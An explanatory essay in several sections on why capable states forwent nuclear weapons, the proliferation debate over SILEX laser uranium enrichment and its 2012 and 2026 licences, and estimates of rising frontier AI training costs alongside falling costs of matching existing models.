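The CIA wrote in 1963 that, apart from China and Israel, only time and "self-imposed restraints" kept the countries on its list from getting nuclear weapons. It traced these restraints to opposition at home or abroad, cost, and the lack of a strong reason to go ahead.

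The reasons differed by country. All of Canada's political parties agreed it did not need its own weapons. Sweden's government repeatedly said it was about to decide whether to build them, then postponed the decision. The analysts saw a "deep-rooted reluctance" in Japan, and an estimate the following year again put the odds against a Japanese bomb, partly because of domestic opposition (summarised in the National Security Archive's *Declassified 1964 National Intelligence Estimate Predicts India's Bomb But Not Israel's*).

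West Germany had the clearest security motive of the countries that abstained, because it faced Soviet forces across its border. It had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, and it relied on American protection. The analysts expected German interest to grow if Germans began to doubt that the United States would defend them with nuclear weapons. The Kennedy administration proposed a shared NATO nuclear force, partly to make separate European forces less attractive, but never put it into practice.

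According to Lavoy, American intelligence analysts concluded in 1985 that the incentives to build weapons "have not been as strong as once thought", which supports this explanation. They also found that over the previous decade the expected drawbacks of a programme had grown and the expected benefits had shrunk. Many of the drawbacks were political, because the superpowers and other suppliers were by then cooperating against new programmes.

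Kemp concludes that if nearly any state can build a centrifuge, governments that want to limit nuclear weapons have to reduce the desire for them. He told MIT News that most states that could build nuclear weapons seem satisfied with having the option, and that they value good relations with countries such as the United States more than an arsenal. He also gives some weight to norms, the shared belief that acquiring the weapons is wrong, and notes that the first resolution of the United Nations General Assembly called for abolishing them.

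This argument is circular if the only evidence that a state did not want the bomb is that it never built one. The 1963 ratings avoid that problem because officials made them in advance. Sincere reluctance is still hard to distinguish from fear of an ally's reaction, and a government may feel both.

Motives can also change. Several Persian Gulf states said they were interested in nuclear energy soon after Iran's centrifuge programme became popular at home. DW (2026) reports that researchers at the Stockholm institute see more governments relying on nuclear weapons for defence, including Finland and Sweden since they joined NATO. Relying on an ally's weapons is different from building them, but whether countries like Sweden continue to forgo their own now depends more on the alliance.

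### Pressure and force

Governments have sometimes tried to stop a programme directly. The Kennedy administration considered bombing China's nuclear sites together with the Soviet Union, but the Soviets refused. Another plan was for covert attacks with help from the Chinese nationalists. According to Lavoy, the United States gave up on both because it knew too little about the programme, feared a wider war and did not think China's small arsenal justified the risk. China tested its first weapon in October 1964.

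Attacks on weaker states have had mixed results. Iraq turned to centrifuges after losing its Osirak reactor, and Iran kept its knowledge after losing its plants. Syria, however, is not known to have rebuilt the reactor that Israel bombed in 2007.

Pressure from an ally can work at an earlier stage. In the 1970s the United States pushed South Korea and Taiwan, which both depended on it for defence, to abandon work that could have led to weapons. A government that expects such pressure may never start a programme. The historical record probably understates the effect of threats because historians cannot count programmes that never began. But coercion cannot explain much of the restraint in Canada or Sweden, where domestic politics had already made a weapons programme unlikely.

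### Countries that enrich without weapons

Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil all enrich uranium, so the difficulty of enrichment does not explain why they have no nuclear weapons.

Japan's only enrichment plant, at Rokkasho, stopped production in 2017 and resumed in 2023. Its owner plans to reach 450,000 SWU a year by 2028, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Japan gets new U for enrichment as global power and fuel plans*. That capacity would fuel about three large reactors or, in theory, make material for about 45 simple weapons a year. Germany and the Netherlands host much larger Urenco plants. Urenco's plan to add 4.6 million SWU of capacity over the next decade includes both plants, and Nuclear Engineering International reports that the company's American site will expand too.

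Brazil came closer to a weapons programme. Its navy began secret centrifuge work at the end of the 1970s, during military rule, and the government announced in 1987 that it had enriched uranium. The navy wanted fuel for submarines. *China May Have Helped Pakistan Nuclear Weapons Design, Newly Declassified Intelligence Indicates* (Burr, 2013) notes that American intelligence analysts questioned whether Brazil and its rival Argentina were also seeking a weapon.

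Both countries had returned to civilian rule by 1985. In 1991 they created a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear sites, and Brazil joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1998. Brazil kept its centrifuges and in 2006 opened a small enrichment plant at Resende, which the IAEA inspects. The refusal of 1954 did not stop Brazil from mastering enrichment. Better relations with Argentina and a change of government did more to keep the programme peaceful, after Brazil had already overcome the technical barrier.

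### Countries that buy their fuel

Sweden, Italy and Australia developed centrifuges but have no enrichment plants. Sweden still runs nuclear reactors and buys enrichment abroad. South Korea has more than twenty reactors and an advanced engineering industry, but it also buys enrichment abroad, and its nuclear agreement with the United States restricts enrichment at home.

A high price would not stop these countries from enriching for themselves. Wood and colleagues calculated that enriching at home, even at triple the market price, would add less than 10 percent to the cost of nuclear power. For a large reactor, the extra cost would be about $32 million a year at 2025 prices. A government worried about its fuel supply could easily decide that this was worth paying.

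But by the same figures, a country gains little by enriching at home, because it would spend years and perhaps billions of dollars to replace a service that is already a small part of its electricity bill. Buying fuel can also limit a state's military options. In 1963 Italy was building three large reactors. Two of them needed enriched fuel, which suppliers sold only under safeguards, so analysts ruled out their use for weapons.

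This arrangement is vulnerable because it depends on trust. Wood and colleagues note that the fuel market has worked mainly between friendly countries, and that no state has supplied nuclear fuel to an enemy. A country that fears being cut off may want its own plant whatever the price. The introductory letter to Macdonald's *More than We Need*, a study of world enrichment capacity, raises this concern about Saudi Arabia, South Korea and Turkey. The world had more enrichment capacity than it needed at the time, so a fuel shortage could not have been their reason to build.

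### What the statistical studies found

In *Importing the Bomb* (2009), Matthew Kroenig found that states were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons if they had received "sensitive nuclear assistance", which he defined as help designing or building a weapon, a transfer of significant amounts of weapons material, or help building a plant to enrich uranium or extract plutonium. He found no similar effect from ordinary civil assistance. This supports the view that technical difficulty is a real barrier, since help would otherwise make little difference.

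Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) used data on more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. It found that countries that received peaceful nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes and to complete them, especially if they faced security threats. Fuhrmann argues that civil cooperation makes leaders more willing to begin a weapons programme because it lowers the cost.

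Other scholars disputed this conclusion. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) accepts that a civil programme gives a state more technical ability, but argues that it also makes a secret weapons effort easier to discover and sanctions more painful. On this view, these political risks offset the technical advantage, and countries with nuclear energy programmes have not been significantly more likely to acquire nuclear weapons.

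Kroenig's and Fuhrmann's results are also hard to interpret because a government already interested in weapons has more reason to seek help. Controlling for security threats and wealth reduces this problem but cannot remove it, because nobody can observe a government's intentions directly. Montgomery and Sagan, in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation* (2009), warned that such studies also depend on uncertain dates and disputed classifications. Only eight states built weapons after the United States and the Soviet Union, so reclassifying one or two can change a result. The studies make it plausible that help lets a determined state build weapons sooner, but they do not show how many states would have built them if the technology had been cheaper.

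### How much cost explains

Five countries in McNamara's table could have tested a weapon within about six years but never built one: Canada, Sweden, West Germany, Italy and Japan. Cost was at most a secondary reason why they didn't. Egypt was the only country in the table with a strong motive and no realistic way to act on it. It asked the Soviet Union and China for weapons, and both refused. Its main difficulty was a lack of industry and trained people, which is part of the entry cost, but money alone could not quickly fix it. Pakistan faced similar difficulties and overcame them with stolen designs.

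Cost also matters to undecided governments. India's leaders in 1963 were reluctant to take money from other economic and military projects, and a cheaper programme might have tempted them sooner. A moderate price can deter a country with weak reasons to build a weapon, while one that believes its survival is at stake will pay a great deal. If costs had fallen as much as McNamara expected, a few more states might have built weapons, but probably not the dozen or so that Kennedy feared.

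Cost explains more about enrichment for fuel, since a state that doesn't want weapons or fear losing its supply has little reason to pay for a plant. Sweden fits this explanation, as it developed its own centrifuge but decided to buy enrichment.

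## Did laser enrichment lower the barrier, as critics of its licensing feared?

Laser enrichment has not lowered the barrier, because nobody has yet run a commercial laser plant. The United States licensed one in September 2012, but its owners never built it. The government licensed another, in Kentucky, on 30 November 2026. Critics of the first licence feared that a cheaper and more compact method would help states make weapons material in secret, but much of what they predicted depended on the technology succeeding commercially.

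### How lasers separate isotopes

Laser enrichment separates uranium isotopes by the light they absorb, whereas diffusion and centrifuges rely on their difference in mass. A precisely tuned laser gives energy to uranium-235 and leaves most of the uranium-238 unaffected. In atomic vapour laser isotope separation (AVLIS), operators heat uranium metal into a vapour, lasers knock an electron off the uranium-235 atoms, and an electric field draws these charged atoms to a collector. Separation of isotopes by laser excitation (SILEX) uses molecules of uranium hexafluoride gas instead of single atoms. An infrared laser excites the molecules that contain uranium-235, which then behave slightly differently as the gas flows, so equipment can draw off a stream richer in uranium-235. *SILEX*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that each pass enriches the gas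 only modestly and that the developer keeps the engineering details secret.

Laser enrichment is attractive because it can have a higher separation factor than the 1.2 to 1.5 of a typical centrifuge. The factor depends on how selectively the laser light acts on one isotope. An ideal cascade with a hypothetical factor of 2 per stage would need only eight or nine stages to make reactor fuel, compared with 32 at a factor of 1.2. Fewer stages could mean a smaller plant, but not necessarily a cheaper one, because the lasers add to the cost.

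### AVLIS

The U.S. government backed AVLIS in 1985, the year it abandoned its centrifuge plant in Ohio. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California developed the process, and the World Nuclear Association says the research cost about $2 billion. USEC took over the project in the 1990s along with the government's enrichment business. The process worked, but USEC suspended the project in June 1999 because it judged that the expected returns did not justify the risk.

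The promise of cheap laser enrichment helped end the American centrifuge programme. Fourteen years later, USEC had neither method ready to replace its ageing diffusion plants, and it went back to the centrifuge.

USEC's decision was commercial, and a government that wanted weapons would not have worried about returns, so other countries' attempts are better evidence of the technical difficulty. Slakey and Cohen, two of the best-known critics of SILEX, wrote in 2010 that more than 20 countries had "dabbled" in laser enrichment over two decades without much success. Iraq and South Korea both had secret laser programmes, according to The National Interest's *Is America About to Launch a New Wave of Nuclear Proliferation?*, which cites the IAEA. Neither is known to have produced a useful quantity of enriched uranium that way.

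### The petition and the licence

Two scientists at the Australian company Silex Systems invented SILEX in Sydney in the 1990s. A venture led by General Electric acquired the rights in 2006 and set up Global Laser Enrichment (GLE) to build a plant at Wilmington, North Carolina. By 2012 GLE's owners were General Electric, Hitachi of Japan and the Canadian uranium company Cameco.

In November 2010 the American Physical Society, the main association of American physicists, petitioned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to require a proliferation assessment from every company applying to build an enrichment plant or a plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel. Francis Slakey, a Georgetown University physicist and the society's associate director of public affairs, filed the petition. At the time the Commission, which licenses American nuclear plants, checked an applicant's security measures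 one by one and did not ask for an overall judgement of whether the technology would help other countries get the bomb.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission received 2,389 responses, according to its *Nuclear Proliferation Assessment in Licensing Process for Enrichment or Reprocessing Facilities* (2013). Most were identical emails supporting the petition. Another 50 letters supported it, some from members of Congress, and two opposed it.

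On 5 September 2012, weeks before the licensing decision, 19 nonproliferation experts wrote to the Commission asking for an assessment of the Wilmington plant. The signatories included the former commissioner Peter Bradford and the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel. Physicians for Social Responsibility's *19 Experts* (2012) summarises the letter. The experts cited the Commission's own 2008 manual on enrichment, which said that lasers raised "extra proliferation concerns due to the small size and high separation factors". A Congressional Research Service legal opinion that March also supported their request, concluding that the Commission had the authority to require assessments.

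The Commission's licensing board approved the plant on 19 September 2012, and the staff issued the licence on 25 September. A week later the Commission's chair, Macfarlane (2012), told Physicians for Social Responsibility that the staff were still reviewing the petition to require an assessment for such licences. The Commission denied the petition in June 2013, more than eight months after GLE received its licence.

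### Would a laser plant be easier to hide?

Slakey and Cohen argued that a very efficient enrichment plant might be too small for satellites to identify and use too little power to give off detectable heat. They cited a company statement that SILEX needed 75 percent less space than a centrifuge plant. Centrifuge plants were already hard to find, as Iran had shown by hiding one near Qom.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission replied that the Wilmington plant would be "one-third to one-half smaller" than a centrifuge plant and would use a similar amount of energy. It would occupy nearly 100 acres, with a main building of about 600,000 square feet (56,000 square metres) and sections 160 feet high. The Commission also expected laser plants to leave distinctive traces in the environment, and said it knew of no new enrichment technology too small or too efficient to detect.

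These figures describe a plant that nobody was trying to hide. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, raised this objection in Physics Today's *APS questions new uranium enrichment technology* (2012). He said an assessment should consider a much smaller plant built for weapons, and noted that Khan's plant of 3,000 centrifuges was less than a hundredth the size of a modern commercial one. By the earlier estimate for a simple weapon, a bomb a year takes around 10,000 SWU, while the Kentucky plant's licence allows 6 million. The energy comparison is not very reassuring either, because centrifuge plants already use little power.

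The critics' figures had weaknesses too. In 2006 a Silex executive told Australian legislators that the process might be 1.6 to 16 times as efficient as first-generation centrifuges. At a briefing in Congress six years later, Slakey used only the upper figure and compared SILEX with centrifuges in general, according to Physics Today. Modern centrifuges are more efficient than the first generation, so at the lower end of the range SILEX might offer little or no advantage over them.

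Neither side knew whether SILEX could make highly enriched uranium, either. Acton said in July 2010 that he would be less concerned if it turned out to be bad at this, but "we just don't know". GLE promised controls to keep the Wilmington plant's product below 8 percent uranium-235. Such controls protect against misuse of that plant but not of a copy built elsewhere.

### Would success lead to copying?

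The petition warned that commercial success might itself attract governments seeking weapons. Slakey and Cohen thought enrichment methods reached such governments only after someone had shown that the methods worked in industry or at production scale, so even a delay would be useful. Acton expected other countries to develop their own versions if GLE succeeded, whether or not its secrets leaked.

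The history of the centrifuge only partly fits Slakey and Cohen's argument. Khan did take his designs from a company that was building commercial plants, but most of the independent programmes that Kemp counted began with Zippe's reports, published a decade before Urenco existed. Their engineers needed to know that the machine worked, but not whether it was profitable. Several supporters of the petition similarly argued in their comments to the Commission that a working pilot plant could be dangerous even if it was inefficient.

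The critics could point to a poor record of keeping enrichment methods secret. Slakey and Cohen listed electromagnetic separation, the centrifuge and later centrifuge designs as methods that had spread despite secrecy. Kemp made a similar prediction about SILEX in July 2012, writing that "sensitive information will leak, and more states will become interested", as quoted in Ploughshares' *A Watershed Moment for Proliferation* (2012). GLE's majority owner, GE Hitachi, insisted that everyone with knowledge of the process had proper clearance, but Acton said the challenge would be to prevent leaks over decades of operation.

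The Nuclear Regulatory Commission answered the argument about leaks by citing its rules. Only cleared staff who need the information may see classified designs, and inspectors visit each enrichment company every year. The industry had also volunteered for extra security measures. The Commission answered the argument about imitation by saying that a government's decision to pursue enrichment also depended on its politics, expertise, money and treaty obligations. It would not consider whether a licence might show other countries that a technology worked, because its job was to apply the law to the proposed plant.

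This does not answer much of the critics' case. Security rules can make theft harder, but they cannot stop foreign engineers from learning that a method works. The Commission's point about motives is sound, and history supports it, since some states could have built weapons but did not. The point applies less well to the few governments that already want weapons and are choosing how to make the material.

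### Who should assess the risk?

The Commission refused mainly because it thought a company's assessment would be of little value, since companies have no access to intelligence about which governments are seeking enrichment technology. The State Department and other agencies have that intelligence, and the Commission considered a hearing about one American plant the wrong place to make foreign policy. It also said that the government had already assessed SILEX in 1999, before allowing the technology to come from Australia.

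That assessment is secret, but the Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy (2011) described it second-hand in a letter to the State Department. According to the letter, the assessment found that wide adoption of SILEX could raise serious proliferation concerns, but that the practical risk was limited because the process would probably fail commercially. If this account is right, the Commission relied on a reassurance that would no longer hold if the plant it had just licensed succeeded commercially.

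GLE had commissioned its own review. The reviewers concluded that a commercial SILEX plant would be no riskier than a centrifuge plant, and that the technology was far beyond the abilities of the countries most likely to want a bomb. The company did not publish the review, saying it contained proprietary information. Acton said the review was seven pages long and that three of those pages were biographies of the reviewers.

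The Commission therefore had good reason to doubt assessments written by applicants, and GLE's review was a good example of the problem. But under the petition, government experts would also examine those assessments. Slakey told Physics Today that the Commission could borrow expertise from the Department of Energy.

In 2010, an unnamed American official and representatives of the company also argued against the critics, saying that refusing the licence would return the rights to Australia, where the United States would have less control over the technology. This is a reason to think carefully before refusing a licence, but the petition asked only for an assessment before the decision.

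Critics also wanted to weigh the risk against the benefit to the public, which they considered small. Slakey and Cohen calculated that an average American household would save 66 cents a month if lasers halved the cost of enrichment and producers passed on all the savings. In their more generous scenario, the household would save $1.85 a month if SILEX took the whole market, or about 45 cents if it took the quarter that the company hoped for.

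They based the halving on a claim that enrichment efficiency follows Moore's law, the steady doubling seen in computer chips. That claim is wrong, because most of the saving in electricity came from a single change of method. But assuming a smaller improvement would only reduce their estimate of the savings further. They also left out the value of a supply independent of Russia, which later became one of the main arguments for building the plant.

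### Technical assessments since the denial

The most detailed public analysis came three years after the denial, when Snyder's *A Proliferation Assessment of Third Generation Laser Uranium Enrichment Technology* (2016) modelled a process that SILEX may resemble. According to a summary by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (2016), a group of independent experts, Snyder found that a plant able to make material for at least one weapon a year might need less space, energy and technical skill than a comparable centrifuge plant. The panel called his assessment preliminary and asked for a formal public one by people with access to the real design.

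Snyder's paper undercuts the Commission's claim that it knew of no technology of this kind, but Snyder's model is based on published physics and cannot show how well a secret machine performs or how hard it is to build. The record of the twenty or so countries that tried laser enrichment gives more reason than the model does to think that building one is difficult.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment*, a commentary from the Washington security organisation NTI, reports a 2016 estimate that a laser enrichment plant for weapons could be smaller than a basketball court. NTI contrasts this with commercial centrifuge plants, which often cover tens of thousands of square metres. The contrast exaggerates the advantage of lasers, because a centrifuge plant for one weapon a year would also be small. NTI accepts that a secret laser programme would still be technically demanding and that many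 states would struggle to obtain powerful lasers.

CSIS considers the technology out of reach for terrorist groups and worries more about industrially capable states such as Iran. Inspectors know what centrifuge plants and their components look like, but a laser plant would use equipment that many civilian industries also buy. A 2021 presentation at the US National Academies added that people who had worked on the American project could take their knowledge to a hidden plant. It also raised the possibility that a country could develop the necessary skills through ordinary laser research that didn't look like enrichment.

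An article from the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, complained that arms control groups seemed more disturbed by American progress with laser enrichment than by Iran's announcements about its own. The complaint about priorities is fair, but the critics argued that American success might make programmes like Iran's more likely to work.

### From Wilmington to Paducah

GLE never used its 2012 licence. The company abandoned the Wilmington plant because of poor market conditions, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Energy Security Monitor Vol. 1 No. 2*. Enrichment prices fell to $34 per SWU in 2018, and a new method had to compete with centrifuges that established producers had already paid for.

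The licence ended on 5 January 2021. That year Silex and Cameco bought out GE Hitachi. According to Freedom Bunker's *NRC Clears GLE's Paducah Laser Enrichment Plant Two Months Early* (2026), Silex now owns 51 percent of GLE and Cameco owns 49 percent, with an option to raise its share to 75 percent.

The new owners plan to build at Paducah, next to the diffusion plant that closed in 2013. Under a 2016 agreement with the Department of Energy, GLE can process 200,000 tonnes of the depleted uranium that plant left behind. The company expects this to last 30 to 40 years. It would first raise the uranium-235 content back to the natural level, for use in other enrichment plants or in reactors that run on natural uranium.

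If the depleted uranium contains 0.3 percent uranium-235 and the plant reduces what is left to 0.15 percent, the SWU formula gives about 3.7 kilograms of feed and 1.0 SWU for each kilogram of natural-grade uranium. Producing the 2,000 tonnes a year that the licence allows would use about 2.1 million SWU, roughly a third of the licensed capacity. The remaining capacity could go towards reactor fuel. The percentages are assumptions, but at that rate the feed would last about 27 years, close to the company's estimate.

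GLE completed a large-scale demonstration at Wilmington in 2025. It says the technology reached level 6 on the nine-level scale that American agencies use to rate technical maturity, which means a prototype has worked in realistic conditions. A commercial plant would also have to run reliably for years at an acceptable cost. CSIS notes that independent verification of the company's claims about energy use and performance is limited.

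The Commission accepted the Paducah application in August 2025 and issued the licence two months ahead of schedule. The licence allows the plant to enrich uranium up to 8 percent. Silex's chief executive still described the plant as subject to a final investment decision, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026). GLE aims to begin operating it in 2030.

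Cameco has agreed to buy everything the plant produces, as WKMS's *Global Laser Enrichment granted license for first-of-its-kind uranium facility in Paducah* (2026) reports, and state and local governments have offered incentives worth up to nearly $100 million. But the federal government gave GLE only $28 million in January 2026, when it gave each of three competitors $900 million.

Those competitors could also make the plant less profitable. Freedom Bunker reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that American enrichment capacity will be 132 percent of the country's needs from 2032 if GLE and Urenco both build what they have proposed. An oversupply would lower prices, and low prices ended the Wilmington project.

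The Commission's staff produced a safety evaluation and an environmental impact statement for Paducah. Because the Commission had rejected the petition, GLE did not have to submit a proliferation assessment. After the 2025 demonstration, CSIS still called for a comprehensive public assessment and complained that much of the debate relied on analyses of earlier laser experiments.

### What cheaper laser enrichment would change

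GLE's plans suggest that lasers could reduce the cost of a commercial plant. WKMS puts the cost of the Paducah plant at $1.76 billion. If that pays for all 6 million SWU of licensed capacity, which is uncertain, the cost is about $290 per SWU of yearly capacity, less than a third of USEC's $920 for its centrifuge plant in Ohio. On the same thirty-year terms, the capital charge would be about $19 to $31 per SWU instead of $60 to $98. But GLE's figure is a forecast for a kind of plant that nobody has built, and it could rise too, since USEC's estimate more than doubled before much construction had taken place. The cost of running the lasers could also cancel some of the saving.

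Even a large saving would not give most countries a reason to enrich their own fuel, because importing enrichment would also become more attractive if GLE sold it more cheaply. Laser enrichment would also lower the barrier only if newcomers could use it, but GLE has exclusive rights to SILEX for uranium and the details are classified.

A state that wanted a bomb would not save much money either. Kemp's estimate for a small centrifuge plant is already as low as $20 million, so a cheaper method would lower a cost that has rarely stopped anyone. A method that took less skill or was harder to detect would matter more, because states have struggled to organise the work and have lost plants to sanctions and bombing once other governments found them. This may explain why Kemp saw SILEX as a danger even though he believed that nearly any state can build a centrifuge.

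No country is publicly known to have built a plant like GLE's for either fuel or weapons. GLE reported its first successes in 2010, so this is mild evidence against the critics who thought a successful test would be enough to prompt imitation, but not against Slakey and Cohen, who expected the danger to follow industrial use. Copying would also take time to become known, as Khan's sales of centrifuge technology did.

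## Which costs of frontier AI training are rising, and which are falling?

Spending on the largest frontier AI training runs has grown about 3.5-fold a year. The cost of matching an existing model has been falling, probably several-fold a year, though estimates range from almost no change to a fall of fiftyfold or more. The improvements that let newcomers repeat an old result cheaply also help the leaders, so this falling cost does not mean that newcomers are catching up.

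### The cost of the best model

Training adjusts a model's weights through a very large number of arithmetic operations, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI. A separate Epoch AI summary gives a 90 percent confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold.

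Training costs have risen about 3.5-fold a year, more slowly than the fivefold annual growth in compute, because a dollar buys more computing each year. AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023. Dividing five by 1.49 gives spending growth of about 3.4-fold a year, close to the 3.5-fold figure.

The computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). At those figures, the cost rose about 2.8-fold a year. If costs rose 3.5-fold a year after 2023, a training run in 2026 would cost about $4 billion.

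Nobody outside the companies can check that figure. As of October 2026, there appears to be no public estimate of the training compute of any closed frontier model released that year (a closed model's weights are kept private by its developer). The largest known training run in Epoch AI's summary is that of Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025 and trained with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The fivefold trend is therefore an extrapolation for the newest closed models, and it may be too high. The researcher Anson Ho wrote in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

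The trend will also be hard to sustain. If it continues until 2030, the largest training runs could use roughly 3,000 times as much compute as today's, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). That is equivalent to compute growing fivefold a year for about five years. If spending grew 3.5-fold a year for five years, the cost of a $100 million run would rise to more than $50 billion.

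The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, so if training runs grow fivefold a year, they need twice as large a share of new chips each year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that the leading developers still have room to increase their share, but that investment in AI computing is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Training runs have also been getting about 1.4 times longer each year. Epoch AI estimates that they will reach about nine months by around 2027, after which extending them further would no longer be worthwhile.

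### Measuring the fall

Pilz and colleagues divide the fixed-capability cost into two parts. An investment of i dollars buys b operations, and those operations produce a model with performance p:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b)

Better or cheaper chips provide more compute per dollar, and better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program that classified a standard set of photographs with 93 percent accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5, so the cost fell by a factor of about 3.8 a year. Pilz and colleagues report that chip performance per dollar doubled about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the compute needed for this task every nine months. Together, these two improvements would reduce the cost by a factor of about 3.6 a year, which is close to the actual rate.

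Language models are harder to measure because developers often keep their training compute secret and the tests change. Ho and colleagues made the best-known early estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They began with a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error L from its number of parameters N and the amount of training data D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the error that no amount of training removes, and A, B, α and β are constants. The researchers then let each parameter and each piece of data count for more in later years, and fitted the rates of improvement to models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year.

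A later estimate came from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who first combined 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single capability score. They related a model's score C to its training compute F:

C = k ln F + b

The slope k measures how much extra compute raises the score, and b measures the quality of the training method. The researchers estimated k by comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, since models of the same generation share a training method. This gave an average k of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed score fell by a factor of

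exp(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

each year. The answer depends heavily on k. Using one Llama generation at a time gives annual factors of 5, 4 and 20, and the full range of uncertainty runs from 1 (no improvement) to 50.

Aaron Scher used a more direct method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI. For each of several scores on a benchmark index, Scher measured how quickly the smallest amount of training compute used to reach that score fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was 16-fold per year, and the weighted average was nearly 60-fold.

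### Why the estimates differ

The 2024 estimate covers only pre-training, the first and usually longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Much of recent models' ability also comes from post-training, which teaches them to follow instructions or reason step by step. When post-training raises a model's score without using much compute, the improvement looks like a large gain in efficiency. This is one reason the estimates based on newer models are higher.

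The studies also differ in how they treat distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Ho and Denain's group excluded models they knew to be distilled, because they wanted to relate performance to a model's own training compute. Scher included them, arguing that developers will naturally use existing models to train new ones. The choice can matter a great deal, since DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with only 3 percent of the compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher.

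Scher's figure is therefore more relevant to how quickly others can repeat a result, which Scher calls catch-up progress, than to how quickly better methods improve the best models. Catch-up can be faster because a follower knows that the result is possible and may know roughly how the leader achieved it.

None of the estimates is precise. Scher's results for individual benchmark scores ranged from a twofold to a roughly 30,000-fold fall per year. A critic commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* on the forum LessWrong suspected that a few models with unusually wasteful training had inflated the result. Removing two of them lowered the weighted average to 44-fold but left the median at 16-fold. The critic also noted that developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks, and that reasoning models move some of the cost from training to use. Even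 so, the critic agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up and expected a fall of about 13-fold over the following year, while Scher expected 20-fold.

A comparison of two models from the Chinese Qwen family supports a high estimate of how fast the training compute needed for a given performance is falling. The newer model came out seven and a half months after the older one and performed better with about a tenth of the training compute. That is a fall of about 40-fold a year, though Scher chose these models partly because both were unusually efficient.

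A new method may also save more compute in a large run than in a small one. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training small models with old and new methods. Replacing the LSTM, an older design, with a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Extrapolating the results to 10²³ FLOP, five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiments, gave an average efficiency improvement of about 2.2-fold a year.

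At that larger scale, the move to transformers accounted for 72 percent of the improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale, and a better balance between model size and training data accounted for most of the rest. A developer working at 10¹⁶ FLOP would have gained only about 20-fold over ten years. This limits what students and hobbyists gain from new methods, but it matters less to a company with a few million dollars, since GPT-3 used about 10²³ FLOP.

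Ho suspects that much of the apparent progress in algorithms comes from better training data. A tenfold gain every year would mean a millionfold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were released almost six years apart, yet their designs are fairly similar. Ho's best guess is still tenfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes a 2025 guess of about fourfold a year from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic.

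| Estimate | What it covers | Annual fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Leading models, known distilled models excluded | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI, 2025 | Catch-up, distilled models included | 16-fold to 60-fold | 2 to 200, around an overall estimate of 20 |
| Ho's personal guess | All training, including post-training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

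The ranges use different confidence levels, and the one for 2024 comes from a later recalculation. They overlap too much to establish a single rate. There is good evidence for a several-fold fall each year, and the higher figures are more plausible for a developer who can learn from existing models.

### From $100 million to $1 million

Suppose a company spends $100 million on computing for a training run, and efficiency then improves by a factor of g each year. If the price of compute stays constant, the time until the same result costs $1 million is

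t = ln 100 / ln g

| Annual efficiency gain (g) | Years, constant price of compute | Years, 49 percent more compute per dollar each year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 16 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 60 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

The efficiency estimates range from 3 to 60, but the resulting times range only from about one year to four. GPT-4 was released in March 2023 at a reported cost of up to $100 million. For that model, the first three rates at a constant price give dates of mid-2027, late 2025 and late 2024.

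The $1 million pays for one successful run by a team that already knows what to do, so it leaves out much of a newcomer's entry cost. Failed experiments can be expensive because developers need large trial runs to find out which ideas work. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates how much compute the largest developers use for research as well as for training and serving customers.

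Skilled staff are another expense, since keeping many chips working together is a difficult engineering problem. Data can cost even more. Ho reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data and on the simulated tasks they use in post-training. The calculation also assumes that the developer can buy or rent enough chips at the market price. A follower can avoid some of these costs by using published methods, but Pilz and colleagues note that leading companies have become less willing to publish. OpenAI described the design and training of GPT-2 in detail in 2019 but revealed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023.

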